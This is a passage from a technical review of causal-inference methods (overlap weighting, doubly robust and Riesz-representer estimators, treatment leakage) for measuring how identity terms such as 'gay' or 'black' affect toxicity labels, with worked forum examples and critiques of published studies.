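*What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends overlap weights for medical research. If the outcome varies equally in all contexts, these weights give the most precise estimates of any in their class. When the propensity score comes from a logistic regression, they also exactly balance the average of every feature in that regression. Lu and colleagues add that the weights favour patients who could plausibly have received either treatment, the patients for whom doctors most need evidence. Trimming,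 by contrast, requires the analyst to pick a threshold.

The medical argument is less convincing for identity terms. Contexts in which half the comments contain "gay" are not especially important, and a user whose harmless comment is flagged in an ordinary thread has as much reason to complain as anyone else. Orihara and colleagues object more generally that overlap weights and trimming gain stability by changing the research question. For a term that is rare in every context, ATT weights are also a simpler choice. If no propensity score exceeds 0.1, overlap weights differ from ATT weights by at most 10%, apart from a constant factor, and an average over texts that contain the term is much easier to explain.

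### Keeping the ATE as the target

Orihara and colleagues propose a way to use stable weights and still estimate the ATE. They give each context an importance of

{e(X)(1 − e(X))}^β

where β = 1 corresponds to overlap weights and β = 0 to the ATE. The analyst estimates the effect at several values of β above zero, fits a smooth curve through the results, and extends the curve to β = 0. In the sparse forum, the true values are 13.6 points at β = 0.5 and 16.0 at β = 0.25. A straight line through these two points reaches 18.4 at β = 0, close to the correct 18.

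But the line gives the effect in ordinary threads a weight of 84%, and that effect still depends on 40 comments. The standard error would be about 5.8 points, slightly larger than for a direct estimate of the ATE. With only two contexts, there is no other data to fit the line to. The method is more useful where propensity scores vary continuously and the effect changes smoothly with them, but the estimates for the contexts with the least data then depend on that smoothness.

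Another approach is to generate the missing cases with a model. Kim, Xu and Lin (2025), in *A Technical Exploration of Causal Inference with Hybrid LLM Synthetic Data*, tested this on simulated records with six yes-or-no features and a true ATE of 0.418. IPW gave an estimate of 0.317. Clipping didn't change it, because every record with a very low propensity score was untreated and its weight was already close to 1. When they paired the extreme records with similar ones generated by GPT-2, the estimate rose to 0.404. The test was small and used tabular data, and the result depends on the synthetic records being realistic where real examples are missing. For text, the equivalent would be to have a language model write the kinds of comments missing from the data.

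If one group is absent from some contexts, an analyst who prefers not to extrapolate can report a range for the effect. Suppose nobody on the forum ever used the term in an ordinary thread. The flag rate in those threads is 5% without the term and could be anything from 0% to 100% with it, so the effect there lies between −5 and 95 points. Combined with the 10-point effect in heated threads, this puts the ATE between −2 and 78 points. A range this wide is of little practical use, but it is all the data can establish without further assumptions. The economist Charles Manski introduced such bounds around 1990. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) gives newer bounds for the ATE and the ATT, which use a guess at the propensity score but stay valid even if the guess is wrong.

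### Choosing an estimand when overlap is poor

Liu and colleagues advise analysts to first choose the estimand that fits their question, then ask whether any lack of overlap is structural or random. It is structural if some texts could never contain the term, for instance because one section of a forum blocks every comment that includes it. More data will not help in that case, and the ATE for the whole forum cannot be estimated without extrapolation. A random lack of overlap comes from a small sample or a poor propensity model. The ATE is then still meaningful, though the estimate may be imprecise. No formal test distinguishes the two, so analysts need to know how the texts were produced as well as examine the propensity scores.

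If only a few texts have extreme scores, Liu and colleagues suggest clipping or trimming with a low threshold. If many do, they prefer overlap weights or a similar adjustment to the ATT. In their simulations with poor overlap, 95% intervals for the ATE, ATT and ATU did not achieve nominal coverage even with a correct propensity model, while intervals for the alternative estimands did. But they judged each method against its own estimand, so an interval from overlap weights counted as a success if it contained the effect in the overlap population, even if it missed the ATE.

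They also warn against calculating many estimands and then choosing among the results. The analyst should name one as the main result and present the others as supplementary. Lu and colleagues recommend calculating an overlap-weighted estimate even when the ATE is the main target, because a large difference between the two is a sign of poor overlap or of effects that vary between contexts. They also advise publishing a table of the weighted population's characteristics so readers can see whom the estimate describes.

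The ATE for the original forum is precise enough to report, with an interval of 14.5 to 21.5 points. For the sparse forum, the ATT is a better main result if the audit concerns people who already use the term. If the audit concerns everyone, the auditor should report the ATE with its wide interval, state that the figure for ordinary threads comes from 40 comments, and collect more such comments if possible.

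## Combining an outcome model with weights

Inverse propensity weighting relies on a model of where the term appears. An analyst can instead use an *outcome model*, which predicts the outcome from the context and the treatment. Write g(X, T) for its prediction. The *outcome-only estimate* of the ATE is the average difference between its predictions with and without the term:

ATE estimate = (1/n) Σ [ g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) ]

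where the sum runs over all n texts. If the outcome is a human label, an ordinary toxicity classifier trained on those labels can serve as the outcome model. The analyst adds the term to each text or removes it, and compares the two predictions. This is the same calculation as querying a classifier to audit it, but here the predictions stand in for human labels that nobody collected.

### Why an accurate outcome model can misstate the effect

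Suppose an analyst has only a log of the forum's flags and trains an outcome model on it. The model predicts the right flag rate for every group of comments except one. For ordinary comments with the term it predicts 45% instead of 25%, because most comments with the term come from heated threads and the model has given the term too much of the credit for their high flag rate. The outcome-only estimate is

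0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 points,

nearly twice the true 18.

Training does little to prevent this. The mistake affects 400 of the 10,000 comments and raises the model's mean squared error by less than 2%. It doesn't change any prediction of whether a comment will be flagged, because 25% and 45% are both below 50%. When a term and its usual contexts occur together, many ways of dividing the effect between them predict the observed outcomes almost equally well.

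The outcome model can also introduce error. A linear regression that assumes the term has the same effect in both types of thread would give 14.3 points, the same as overlap weights, because least squares gives the most weight to contexts where comments with and without the term are both common. Larger models usually have penalties against overfitting, which can shrink the estimated effect or shift it to correlated words.

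The usual confidence intervals don't reveal the problem. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021) simulated the effect of petrol prices on consumption in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz*. In their hardest setting, 95% intervals around the outcome-only estimate contained the true effect only about 5% of the time.

### The weighted correction

The observed outcomes show where the outcome model is wrong. The *doubly robust estimator* takes the model's residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, and adds their weighted average to the outcome-only estimate:

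ATE estimate = (1/n) Σ [ g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) ] + (1/n) Σ α(X, T) × (Y − g(X, T))

The weight α is the inverse propensity weight with a sign attached:

α(X, T) = T/e(X) − (1 − T)/(1 − e(X))

The weight is positive for texts with the term and negative for the others. When the propensity scores are estimated, combining an outcome model with these weights is also called augmented inverse propensity weighting.

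In the forum, the 400 ordinary comments with the term have an average residual of 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20 and a weight of 20. Their weighted residuals add up to −1,600, which is −0.16 per comment over the whole forum. The residuals in the other groups average zero, so the corrected estimate is 34 − 16 = 18 points.

The next table shows the same calculation with the two faulty propensity scores from earlier, 0.04 and 0.01, which give these 400 comments weights of 25 and 100 respectively.

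| Outcome model | Weight 20 (correct) | Weight 25 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Predicts 45% instead of 25% | 18 | 14 | −46 |

Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because it is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. If both are wrong, it can be far worse than the outcome model alone. Dividing the correction by the sum of the weights, as the Hájek estimator does, would change the −46 to 15.

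### Why the two errors multiply

The same cancellation that makes weighting work gives a useful identity. Write α* for the ideal weight. For any function h of the context and the treatment (with finite variance),

E[ α*(X, T) h(X, T) ] = E[ h(X, 1) − h(X, 0) ]

Let g* be the true average outcome for each context and treatment. By the identity, the outcome-only estimate has an expected value of E[α*g] and the true ATE is E[α*g*]. The correction has an expected value of E[α(g* − g)]. The bias of the combined estimate is therefore

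E[α*g] − E[α*g*] + E[α(g* − g)] = −E[ (α − α*)(g − g*) ]

The bias is minus the average product of the two models' errors. In the forum, both models are wrong for 4% of the comments. If the weight for these comments is 25, it is too high by 5. The prediction is too high by 0.20, so the bias is −0.04 × 5 × 0.20 = −0.04, or −4 points. If the weight is 100, it is too high by 80, and the bias is −64 points.

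The bias of the combined estimate is at most about the product of the outcome model's error and the propensity model's error. If each error is around a tenth, the bias is at most about a hundredth. This matters for neural networks, whose errors usually shrink more slowly than the sampling error as the data grow. The product can shrink fast enough for ordinary confidence intervals to work even when neither error does on its own.

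The models should not make predictions for the texts they were trained on. An overfitted outcome model has small residuals on its training texts, so the correction, which relies on those residuals, has little effect. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by dividing the texts into parts and predicting each part with models trained on the others. In the petrol simulation, cross-fitting raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect from 84% to 95% for one estimator based on decision trees. But it leaves each model with even fewer examples of a rare identity term to learn from.

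### Learning the weights without dividing by a probability

The correction still needs good weights, and inverting a low propensity score magnifies any error in it. Bansal and Sharma therefore use Chernozhukov and colleagues' method, in which a model learns the weight directly. The ideal weight is called the *Riesz representer*, after the theorem that guarantees it exists.

The aim is to bring α as close as possible to α*, which means minimising

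E[ (α − α*)² ] = E[α²] − 2E[α*α] + E[α*²]

The last term doesn't depend on α, so it can be dropped. The middle term contains the unknown α*, but the identity above, with α in place of h, turns it into something the analyst can calculate. The result is the *Riesz loss*:

E[ α(X, T)² − 2(α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)) ]

The loss contains no probability or division, but it requires the model's output for every text both with and without the term. Lee and Schuler (2025) point out in *RieszBoost* that this means adding a copy of each case with its treatment reversed. For text, making these copies requires the editing that propensity weighting avoids.

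The forum shows what minimising this loss produces. Let a be the weight for ordinary comments with the term, which make up 5% of ordinary comments. The part of the loss that depends on a is

0.05a² − 2a

and it is lowest at a = 1/0.05 = 20, the inverse propensity weight. In the sparse forum, 0.005a² − 2a is lowest at a = 200. If nobody used the term in ordinary threads, only −2a would remain, and the loss would keep falling as a grew. The method has the same ideal weights as IPW and the same need for overlap. According to Bruns-Smith (2026), in *Two Approaches to Direct Estimation of Riesz Representers*, the lowest possible loss is minus the mean squared ideal weight. That is −17.6 in the original forum and −161.6 in the sparse one.

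The Riesz loss may improve stability when data are limited. It penalises errors in the weights directly, so a model that cannot learn a weight of 200 from 40 comments may produce a smaller one. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also uses this loss in evaluations where language models act as judges, partly because accurate classifiers can be badly calibrated.

Bansal and Sharma's examples for the word "kill" suggest that this happens. Comments with "kill" correctly got lower weights when the rest of the text was also violent (1.7 to 1.9) than when it was not (about 6.1). But two comments without the word got −0.56 and −0.82. Both weights are too close to zero for any propensity score e, because the ideal weight for such a comment, −1/(1 − e), is always −1 or lower.

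Smaller weights reduce the variance but may leave some confounding in place. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) gives an example from simulated trials. As overlap worsened, the effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 with one set of weights, but only from 899 to 644 with another. At the worst overlap, estimates that used the second set had nearly seven times as much bias as those that used the first.

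The choice of loss also matters. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, show that fitting a propensity model in the usual way and inverting it is a form of Riesz regression, with a different loss and weights restricted to the inverse-propensity form. In their simulations, learning the weights directly worked better than inverting a propensity score. But the squared loss derived above generally did worse than the alternatives they tried, possibly because it overfits the largest weights. They recommend other losses when overlap is poor, as it usually is with identity terms.

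### A test with a known effect

Bansal and Sharma tested their method on comments from CivilComments with an artificial treatment. They trained a classifier to predict whether a comment was toxic, then put the word "Treated" in front of the comments it predicted were toxic and "Untreated" in front of the rest. To create overlap, they swapped the two words for 1%, 5% or 10% of comments. They then generated new labels so that "Treated" raised the probability of a toxic label by a chosen amount. The predicted toxicity was the confounder, since it influenced both the treatment and the label.

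They compared the outcome-only estimate with two doubly robust estimates, one using propensity weights and one using Riesz weights. Each estimator used either BERT, a language model often used for classification, or its smaller version, DistilBERT. For the Riesz estimator, a single language model processed the text, and separate output layers produced the weight and the predicted label. In tests on infant health data, Chernozhukov and colleagues had found that using two separate networks gave almost three times the error of a shared one.

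The table gives the errors in percentage points when the true effect was 50 points.

| Overlap | Language model | Outcome only | Propensity weights | Riesz weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | BERT | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| 1% | DistilBERT | 17.0 | 61.9 | 15.6 |
| 5% | BERT | 17.4 | 31.4 | 1.5 |
| 5% | DistilBERT | 11.1 | 36.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | BERT | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | DistilBERT | 7.5 | 17.1 | 2.7 |

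Riesz weights did best in every row. Bansal and Sharma also tested true effects of 10 and 30 points, and the Riesz estimate beat the outcome-only estimate in 16 of the 18 combinations overall. Propensity weights often made the outcome model's estimate worse, as the weight of 100 did in the forum example.

The error of 1.4 at 1% overlap is probably lower than is typical. The experiment had 7,000 training texts and 2,000 test texts, so only about 90 comments went against the association between the treatment and the confounder. The efficiency bound implies a standard error of about 5 points even for an estimator that used all 9,000 texts. DistilBERT's error in the same setting was 15.6, barely better than the outcome model's 17.0, so the method can fail when overlap is this poor.

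Bansal and Sharma describe the reported averages as mean absolute errors over three runs, but they give the average of 1.4 a standard error of 3.4, which is impossible for three numbers that cannot be negative. Each entry is more likely to be the absolute value of the average error. If so, overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, and individual runs were less accurate than the table suggests.

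The comparison also put propensity weights at a disadvantage. Bansal and Sharma don't normalise them in their formula and report no calibration or clipping. The experiment is good evidence that Riesz weights beat unadjusted propensity weights on text with strong confounding, but it doesn't show whether they beat well-calibrated, normalised ones.

The true effect is unknown on real text, but estimates from different language models can be compared. For "kill", the propensity-weighted estimate was 36.3 points with BERT and 24.2 with DistilBERT, while the Riesz estimates were 15.8 and 15.1. The agreement between the Riesz estimates suggests that they are stable, though both models could share the same bias.

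### Estimated effects of real words on human labels

The earlier estimates of how "gay", "black", "white" and "guys" affect human labels also come from Riesz weights. The table adds four more words and the raw gaps. Because Bansal and Sharma had resampled the comments so that half were toxic, the raw gap for a rare word is roughly the toxic share among comments with the word minus 50%.

| Word | Toxic share with the word | Approximate raw gap | Estimated effect in points |
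|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 66% | 16 | 22.3 |
| racist | 75% | 25 | 14.6 |
| black | 69% | 19 | 12.9 |
| white | 67% | 17 | 9.9 |
| hate | 68% | 18 | 5.8 |
| you're | 58% | 8 | 2.0 |
| president | 55% | 5 | 0.2 |
| guys | 58% | 8 | 0.1 |

Neither "guys" nor "president" should make a comment toxic, so it is encouraging that adjustment removed almost all of the raw gap for both words. When Bansal and Sharma suggest annotator bias, they assume that "gay" and "black" should have no effect either. The effect of "gay" was strikingly large, almost four times that of "hate".

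There is independent evidence that annotators' attitudes affect their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But they were also less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so prejudice could either raise or lower the estimated effect of "black".

The assumption that these words should have no effect is doubtful, because an annotator is right to mark a comment as toxic when its writer uses "gay" as an insult. The effect of "white" is also only 3 points smaller than that of "black", which is a problem for the bias explanation. Much of both effects could come from remarks about race in general, whichever group they mention. Bansal and Sharma give no estimate for "straight", so the same comparison isn't possible for "gay".

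Leftover confounding is another possible explanation. People often write "black" and "white" in arguments about race, and if the model missed some of the hostility in those arguments, the estimates would be too high. The words are also absent from most contexts, and in that case learned weights tend to be too small to correct the outcome model fully. The paper doesn't say whether the word was deleted from the rest of the text before the model learned its weights. If it wasn't, the context would have revealed the treatment.

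"Gay" is the only word in the table whose estimated effect exceeds its raw gap. Hostility that the adjustment misses cannot explain this alone, because it would only keep the estimate from falling far enough below the raw gap. Comments containing "gay" may be milder than average apart from the word, which would fit the annotator-bias explanation. But the effect could also be larger in comments that don't normally contain the word, where the estimate depends heavily on the outcome model's predictions. Showing annotators edited copies of the same comments and analysing insulting uses separately could help distinguish these explanations.

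The 22.3-point figure also depends on the resampling. Suppose "gay" raises the toxic share from 39% to 61.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. On a forum where 10% of comments would be toxic without the word, the same odds ratio would raise the share to about 22%, an effect of 12 points. The reported standard error for "gay", 1.0 point, comes from three training runs and probably understates the uncertainty from which comments were sampled.

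### Later uses on text

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* combines the two models without inverse weights. It predicts both the outcome and the treatment from the context, with cross-fitting, and then estimates how the unexplained part of the outcome varies with the unexplained part of the treatment. The method can estimate a separate effect for each context. If an analyst assumed a single effect for the whole forum, the method would give 14.3 points. That estimate would be stable, but it would again be for a different estimand.

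In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) adapted Bansal and Sharma's approach to film reviews. Reviews containing "love" were 18.4 points more likely to be positive than other reviews, but the estimated effect of the word was 2.9 points. A large reduction is plausible because many of these reviews use the word to describe the plot, as when a character falls in love.

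Frees and Pollack's validation of CausalSent is weaker than it looks. They inserted an unrelated word, such as "asparagus", into a random half of the reviews and changed labels until the raw gap between the two halves equalled a chosen effect. Because the insertion was random, there was no confounding and overlap was perfect, so subtracting one half's average label from the other's would have given the right answer. CausalSent's average error was still between 2 and 11 points. Frees and Pollack say their errors, at 10% to 22% of the true effect, are well below the 31% to 59% in Bansal and Sharma's test at 1% overlap. But the 31% to 59% range covers only the DistilBERT results. With BERT, Bansal and Sharma's errors were 27%, 2% and 3% of the true effects, in a test that did include confounding.

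CausalSent's estimates were also sensitive to its design. With a more complex output layer for sentiment, it estimated a true effect of 50 points as 3 points on average. When Frees and Pollack allowed the underlying language model to change during training, some estimates exceeded 100 points, which is impossible for a yes-or-no label. On CivilComments, the model exaggerated known effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The version used for "love" had average errors of 5 to 13 points in the test with inserted words, so its estimate of 2.9 points cannot be distinguished from zero. Frees and Pollack recommend checking any such model on data with a known effect before using it on real text. For identity terms, the test data should include confounding and have overlap as poor as in the real data.

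## Choosing which parts of the text to adjust for

Adjusting for the whole context covers every confounder in the text, but it worsens overlap, because the remaining words often reveal whether the term was there. If a comment mentions a mosque, Ramadan and halal food, a language model can predict that the deleted word was "Muslim".

Some features that predict whether a comment contains the term, such as a hostile tone, may also be confounders, which the analyst has to adjust for. Other predictive features are not confounders. Suppose that, in the example forum, a certain hashtag appears in every comment with the term and in no others, and that hashtags don't affect the classifier's output. Adjusting for the hashtag removes no confounding, but a propensity model that includes it will give every comment a score of 0 or 1, and the estimate will be the raw gap of 45.7 points instead of 18. The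 analyst only needs to adjust for the type of thread, where overlap holds. It fails only for the full text, which Gui and Veitch call an apparent overlap violation.

### When "wife" reveals the author

Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) faced this problem in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, where the treatment, the poster's gender, is close to an identity term. They studied a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In 33,421 posts, the posters stated their gender, usually with a tag such as "F26". Men's odds of a negative verdict were 2.2 times women's. Readers may have judged men more harshly, or men may have described worse behavior of their own.

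To separate the two explanations, Betti and colleagues matched men's posts with similar posts by women. They removed the tags and trained BERT to predict the author's gender from the remaining text. For one post, about whether to attend a father's funeral, the model gave a 96% probability that the author was a man. When they changed "wife" to "husband", the probability fell to 5%. A woman's post telling the same story about her husband would have been an ideal match, but the two posts would not have been matched because their propensity scores would have been too different.

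They fixed this by randomly swapping gendered words half the time during training, so that these words no longer predicted the author's gender. The new model gave the funeral post a 26% probability of having a male author, and 25% with its gendered words swapped. A post by a pregnant woman still scored 2% to 3% with either wording. That score is rightly low because hardly any man could have written the post, and no change to the model will produce a match for it.

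The repair improved overlap but barely changed the estimated effect, perhaps because the matching also required similar content, the same topic and writers of similar age. At the matching threshold that Betti and colleagues examined most closely, 699 pairs remained, and men received negative verdicts 6 percentage points more often. Human raters then checked 100 pairs. The difference was 3 points among pairs they judged similar and 30 among the rest, so poor matches probably account for much of the 6 points. But the 95% interval for the similar pairs ran from −10 to 16 points, too wide to rule out a modest bias against men.

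The repair also changes what the estimate measures. Matching a man who writes about his wife with a woman who writes about her husband pairs stories that differ in the spouse's gender as well as the author's. If readers sympathise more with wives than with husbands, the estimated effect of the author's gender will include that difference.

### Treatment leakage

Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, studied the same problem for treatments that happen outside the text, such as a medical or economic policy. *Treatment leakage* occurs when a text used to capture a confounder also contains traces of the treatment. They had GPT-2 write documents for a test in which the true effect was 5. Some paragraphs reflected the confounder and others the treatment, so the researchers knew exactly which paragraphs to remove.

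| What the analysis adjusted for | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Recorded confounders only, no text | −2.3 |
| The whole document | −7.0 |
| The document without its treatment paragraphs | 3.5 |
| The document without its treatment and confounder paragraphs | −2.9 |

Daoud and colleagues found that adjusting for the whole document was worse than ignoring the text. The propensity scores clustered near 0 and 1, so weighting barely changed the estimate. Removing too much text was also harmful, because it removed the confounder. Even the best version relied on knowing where each paragraph came from, and they leave open how to find such passages automatically in real documents.

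### Gui and Veitch's estimator

Gui and Veitch avoid having to sort the words by hand. Their method uses the outcome to decide what matters: if some wording doesn't change the predicted outcome, the analyst can ignore it. It has four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict each text's outcome with the treatment, g(X, 1), and without it, g(X, 0).
2. Discard the text and keep only these two predictions.
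3. Estimate the propensity score from the two predictions.
4. Combine the predictions and the propensity scores in a doubly robust estimate.

In the first step, the model has a separate output for each of the two predictions. With a single output, it could ignore the treatment variable and infer the treatment from the text instead. A third output, used only during training, predicts the treatment to make the model less likely to discard confounders. The method also uses cross-fitting.

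In the forum, a good outcome model would predict flag rates of 70% and 60% for every heated comment, and 25% and 5% for every ordinary one. The hashtag does not affect these predictions. Half of the comments with the first pair of predictions contain the term, compared with 5% of those with the second pair. The propensity scores are therefore 0.5 and 0.05, as they should be.

The last step estimates an ATT:

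ATT estimate = (1/n₁) { Σ [Y − g(X, 0)] − Σ ê/(1 − ê) × [Y − g(X, 0)] }

where n₁ is the number of texts with the term, the first sum runs over those texts and the second over the others. In the forum, the first sum is 1,000 × 0.10 + 400 × 0.20 = 180. The second is zero because the predictions for comments without the term are correct on average. The estimate is 180/1,400, or 12.9 points, the correct ATT.

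The propensity scores can't correct for a bad outcome model here, because they come from its predictions. Suppose the model didn't account for the type of thread and predicted 57.1% and 11.4% for every comment. Every comment would then have a propensity score of 0.14, and the estimate would be the raw gap of 45.7 points. An ordinary doubly robust estimator with the correct propensity scores would still give 12.9 points.

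### What the method assumes

Gui and Veitch prove that the method recovers their estimand under these conditions:

- The text contains every confounder.
- Readers perceive the treatment that the writer intended.
- Wording that depends only on the treatment affects the outcome only by revealing the treatment.
- Overlap holds once that wording is set aside.

The second condition is easy to meet when the treatment is the presence of a word, but the third is harder. If "mosque" appears only in comments that mention Muslims, and the classifier also penalises "mosque", then an accurate outcome model's predictions will depend on that word. The two predictions will therefore contain some information about whether the identity term is present, and overlap may fail. The analyst can at least detect this, because the propensity scores from the third step will cluster near 0 or 1.

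Valid confidence intervals also require the propensity scores to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1 and to vary smoothly with the two predictions. The error of the outcome model must shrink faster than n to the power −1/4 as the number of texts n grows, whereas the simple interval around an outcome-only estimate requires an error that shrinks faster than n to the power −1/2. For 10,000 texts, these two quantities are 0.1 and 0.01, which gives a rough idea of how much less accurate the neural network can be under the new method. The requirement is weaker because there are only two numbers to adjust for, and even simple methods can estimate a propensity score from two numbers with an error that shrinks quickly.

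### Results with simulated outcomes

To test the method, Gui and Veitch used 10,685 Amazon reviews of music. The treatment was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome so that the rating had an effect of 1 or 0, while the product type shifted the outcome by 10 or 20. The model had to infer the product type from the text of the review.

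Gui and Veitch repeated the simulation 100 times in each of eight settings. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% for the outcome-only method. The average bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for the outcome-only method, and was smaller in seven of the eight settings. This is a large improvement, but a 95% interval that contains the true effect only 57% of the time is still misleading. They attribute the low coverage to imperfect outcome predictions, and in further tests coverage rose as the predictions became more accurate.

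Overlap was also high in this test. Five-star ratings made up 60% of the CD reviews and 80% of the others, but an identity term may appear in only a few percent of comments in any context.

They then applied the method to real complaints about financial companies. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a timely response, but the adjusted estimate was that politeness raised the chance by 20.0 points (interval 17.1 to 22.9). The outcome-only estimate was almost the same, at 19.5 points, but its interval was implausibly narrow (19.1 to 19.9). Nobody knows the true effect, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that they are correct, especially as both rely on the same outcome model.

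### Newer methods and what they have been tested on

Later researchers have proposed other ways to choose what to adjust for. The table lists the treatments each group has used to test its method.

| Source | Approach | Treatments tested |
|---|---|---|
| Betti and colleagues | Swap gendered words while training the propensity model | Author's stated gender |
| Gui and Veitch | Reduce each text to two predicted outcomes | Star ratings, politeness |
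| *Text Rationalization* | Keep only the words that matter for confounding | Medical treatments recorded outside the text |
| *Latent Textual Treatments* | Subtract the treatment from a numerical representation of the text | Features that steer a language model's writing |
| Neubrander and colleagues | Hide the words that define the treatment | Positive and negative words, hedging |
| Lin and colleagues | Compare representations and bound the bias from what they omit | Categories of words, weight-loss drugs |

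Only the Reddit study concerns social identity, and its outcome was a moral verdict, not a toxicity score or label. For the other methods, any claim about identity terms is an extrapolation.

### Keeping only the confounding words

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (December 2025) gives every word a weight between 0 and 1 and penalises the model for keeping too many words. A second penalty guards against dropping confounders. Adjustment leaves some variation in both the treatment and the outcome unexplained. If the unexplained parts are related, the selection is probably missing something, but finding no relationship doesn't prove that it is complete.

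The main test used doctors' notes on patients with sepsis, with simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on words such as "shock" and "pneumonia". The average error of the IPW estimate was 0.70, compared with 0.94 to 1.39 for three existing methods. Without the second penalty, the error rose to 0.98, and the model mostly selected unrelated words. With the penalty, its selection included all the words the researchers had used to create the confounding. When they spread the confounding over the whole document instead, selecting words gave more bias than keeping the full text.

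Spread-out confounding is likely in forum comments, where hostility may show in sarcasm or phrasing more than in a few keywords. Training also rewards words that help predict the treatment, so when the treatment is itself part of the text, the model could select "mosque" and "Ramadan" simply because they reveal the missing term. The theory behind the second penalty also assumes that random variation in the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment or the text. Yes-or-no toxicity labels break this assumption because their variance depends on the probability of a toxic label.

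### Subtracting the treatment from a representation

Language models represent a text as a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (February 2026) predicts each of these numbers from the treatment and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted values. This is called *residualising*. For a yes-or-no treatment, this means subtracting each group's average embedding from the embeddings in that group.

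The paper proves an upper bound on the bias that imperfect controls can cause. If the rest of the text still differs between the two groups by at most δ after adjustment, and a one-unit difference changes the outcome by at most L, then the bias is at most 2Lδ. Analysts can't measure δ or L directly, but the bound illustrates the dilemma in choosing controls. Weaker controls leave a larger δ, but stronger ones leave too little variation in the treatment.

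Subtracting group averages can also remove the confounding information. Suppose the forum's embedding is a single number, 1 for heated threads and 0 for ordinary ones. It averages 0.714 for comments with the term and 0.116 for the others. After residualising, both groups average zero. A linear regression on the term and the residualised number gives an effect of 45.7 points, the same as the raw gap. Using the original number instead gives 14.3 points.

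The method is safer in the setting it was designed for, where a language model writes several versions of a response to the same source text, some with more of a feature and some with less. Most of the difference between the groups should then come from the treatment. In simulations on such texts, residualising greatly reduced the bias compared with using the full embedding. But the researchers generated the outcomes from the residualised embedding, so by design it contained all the necessary information. The simulations therefore don't show how well the method would work on comments whose authors chose both the term and the surrounding text.

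### Hiding the words that define the treatment

Neubrander and colleagues (July 2026) argue against erasing everything that predicts the treatment, because confounders predict it too. They tested an existing erasure method, LEACE, on simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5. Its bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment. They propose hiding only the words that define the treatment before the model learns its representation. With weighting, this reduced the bias to 0.009.

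Deleting the defining words from the representation also improved overlap. The share of documents with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 fell from 99.98% to 1.7%. Neubrander and colleagues prove that deletion preserves overlap if the remaining text is related to the treatment only through confounders. For "Muslim", this means that "mosque" and "Ramadan" must not help predict the treatment once the topic and other confounders are known. Whether that holds depends on how the analyst defines the topic.

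Comparing error rates can show whether a representation reveals too much. If a model guesses the treatment more accurately than the true confounders would allow, it must be using something else. However, the true confounders are usually unknown, and the comparison is less informative for rare terms. In the forum, guessing "absent" every time is wrong for 14% of comments, and knowing the type of thread doesn't allow a lower error rate. An error rate below 14% would reveal leakage, but a rate of 14% can't show whether the representation has captured the confounder.

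For language models, Neubrander and colleagues replace the defining words with a placeholder during training and then apply the model to the original text. They compared this with Gui and Veitch's estimator on about 13,500 Amazon reviews of health products, where the treatment was positive rather than negative wording. Under Gui and Veitch's method, only 2% to 6% of propensity scores typically fell between 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows the average bias, with extreme scores clipped for Gui and Veitch's method.

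| Outcome | Confounding | No adjustment | Gui and Veitch | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Low | 0.151 | 0.169 | 0.029 |
| Yes or no | High | 0.235 | 0.191 | 0.100 |
| Numerical | Low | 0.606 | 0.142 | −0.043 |
| Numerical | High | 1.060 | 0.163 | −0.067 |

Gui and Veitch's method removed most of the bias for numerical outcomes but little or none for yes-or-no outcomes, which is discouraging for studies of toxicity labels. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it shows that reducing a text to two predictions doesn't guarantee overlap in practice.

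The method of hiding words would need changes to suit identity terms. The reviews contained either positive or negative words, so both groups had placeholders. If the treatment is the presence of "gay", only comments with the term would have a placeholder, and the model could learn to detect it. The training also penalises propensity scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. In the forum, the correct score for 80% of comments is 0.05, so the penalty would make the model's scores less accurate. The penalty also partly explains why 87% to 98% of scores in these tests fell inside the range, so this high share is weaker evidence of overlap than it seems.

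### Measuring how much omitted language could matter

Whatever an analyst leaves out might contain a confounder. Lin and colleagues, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, calculate how large the resulting bias could be. Their bound for a doubly robust estimate is

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ² is the mean squared error of the outcome model and ν² is the mean squared weight. A richer representation usually lowers σ but raises ν, because it predicts the treatment better. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted language would explain, and C_D² is the mean squared change that including it would make to the weights, relative to ν².

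The *robustness value* is the estimated effect divided by σν. Omitted language cannot reverse the sign of the effect as long as C_Y × C_D is smaller than the robustness value. In the original forum, σ² is 0.089 and ν² is 17.6, so σν is 1.25 and the robustness value is 0.18/1.25 = 0.14. In the sparse forum, where the weights are larger, the robustness value is 0.05.

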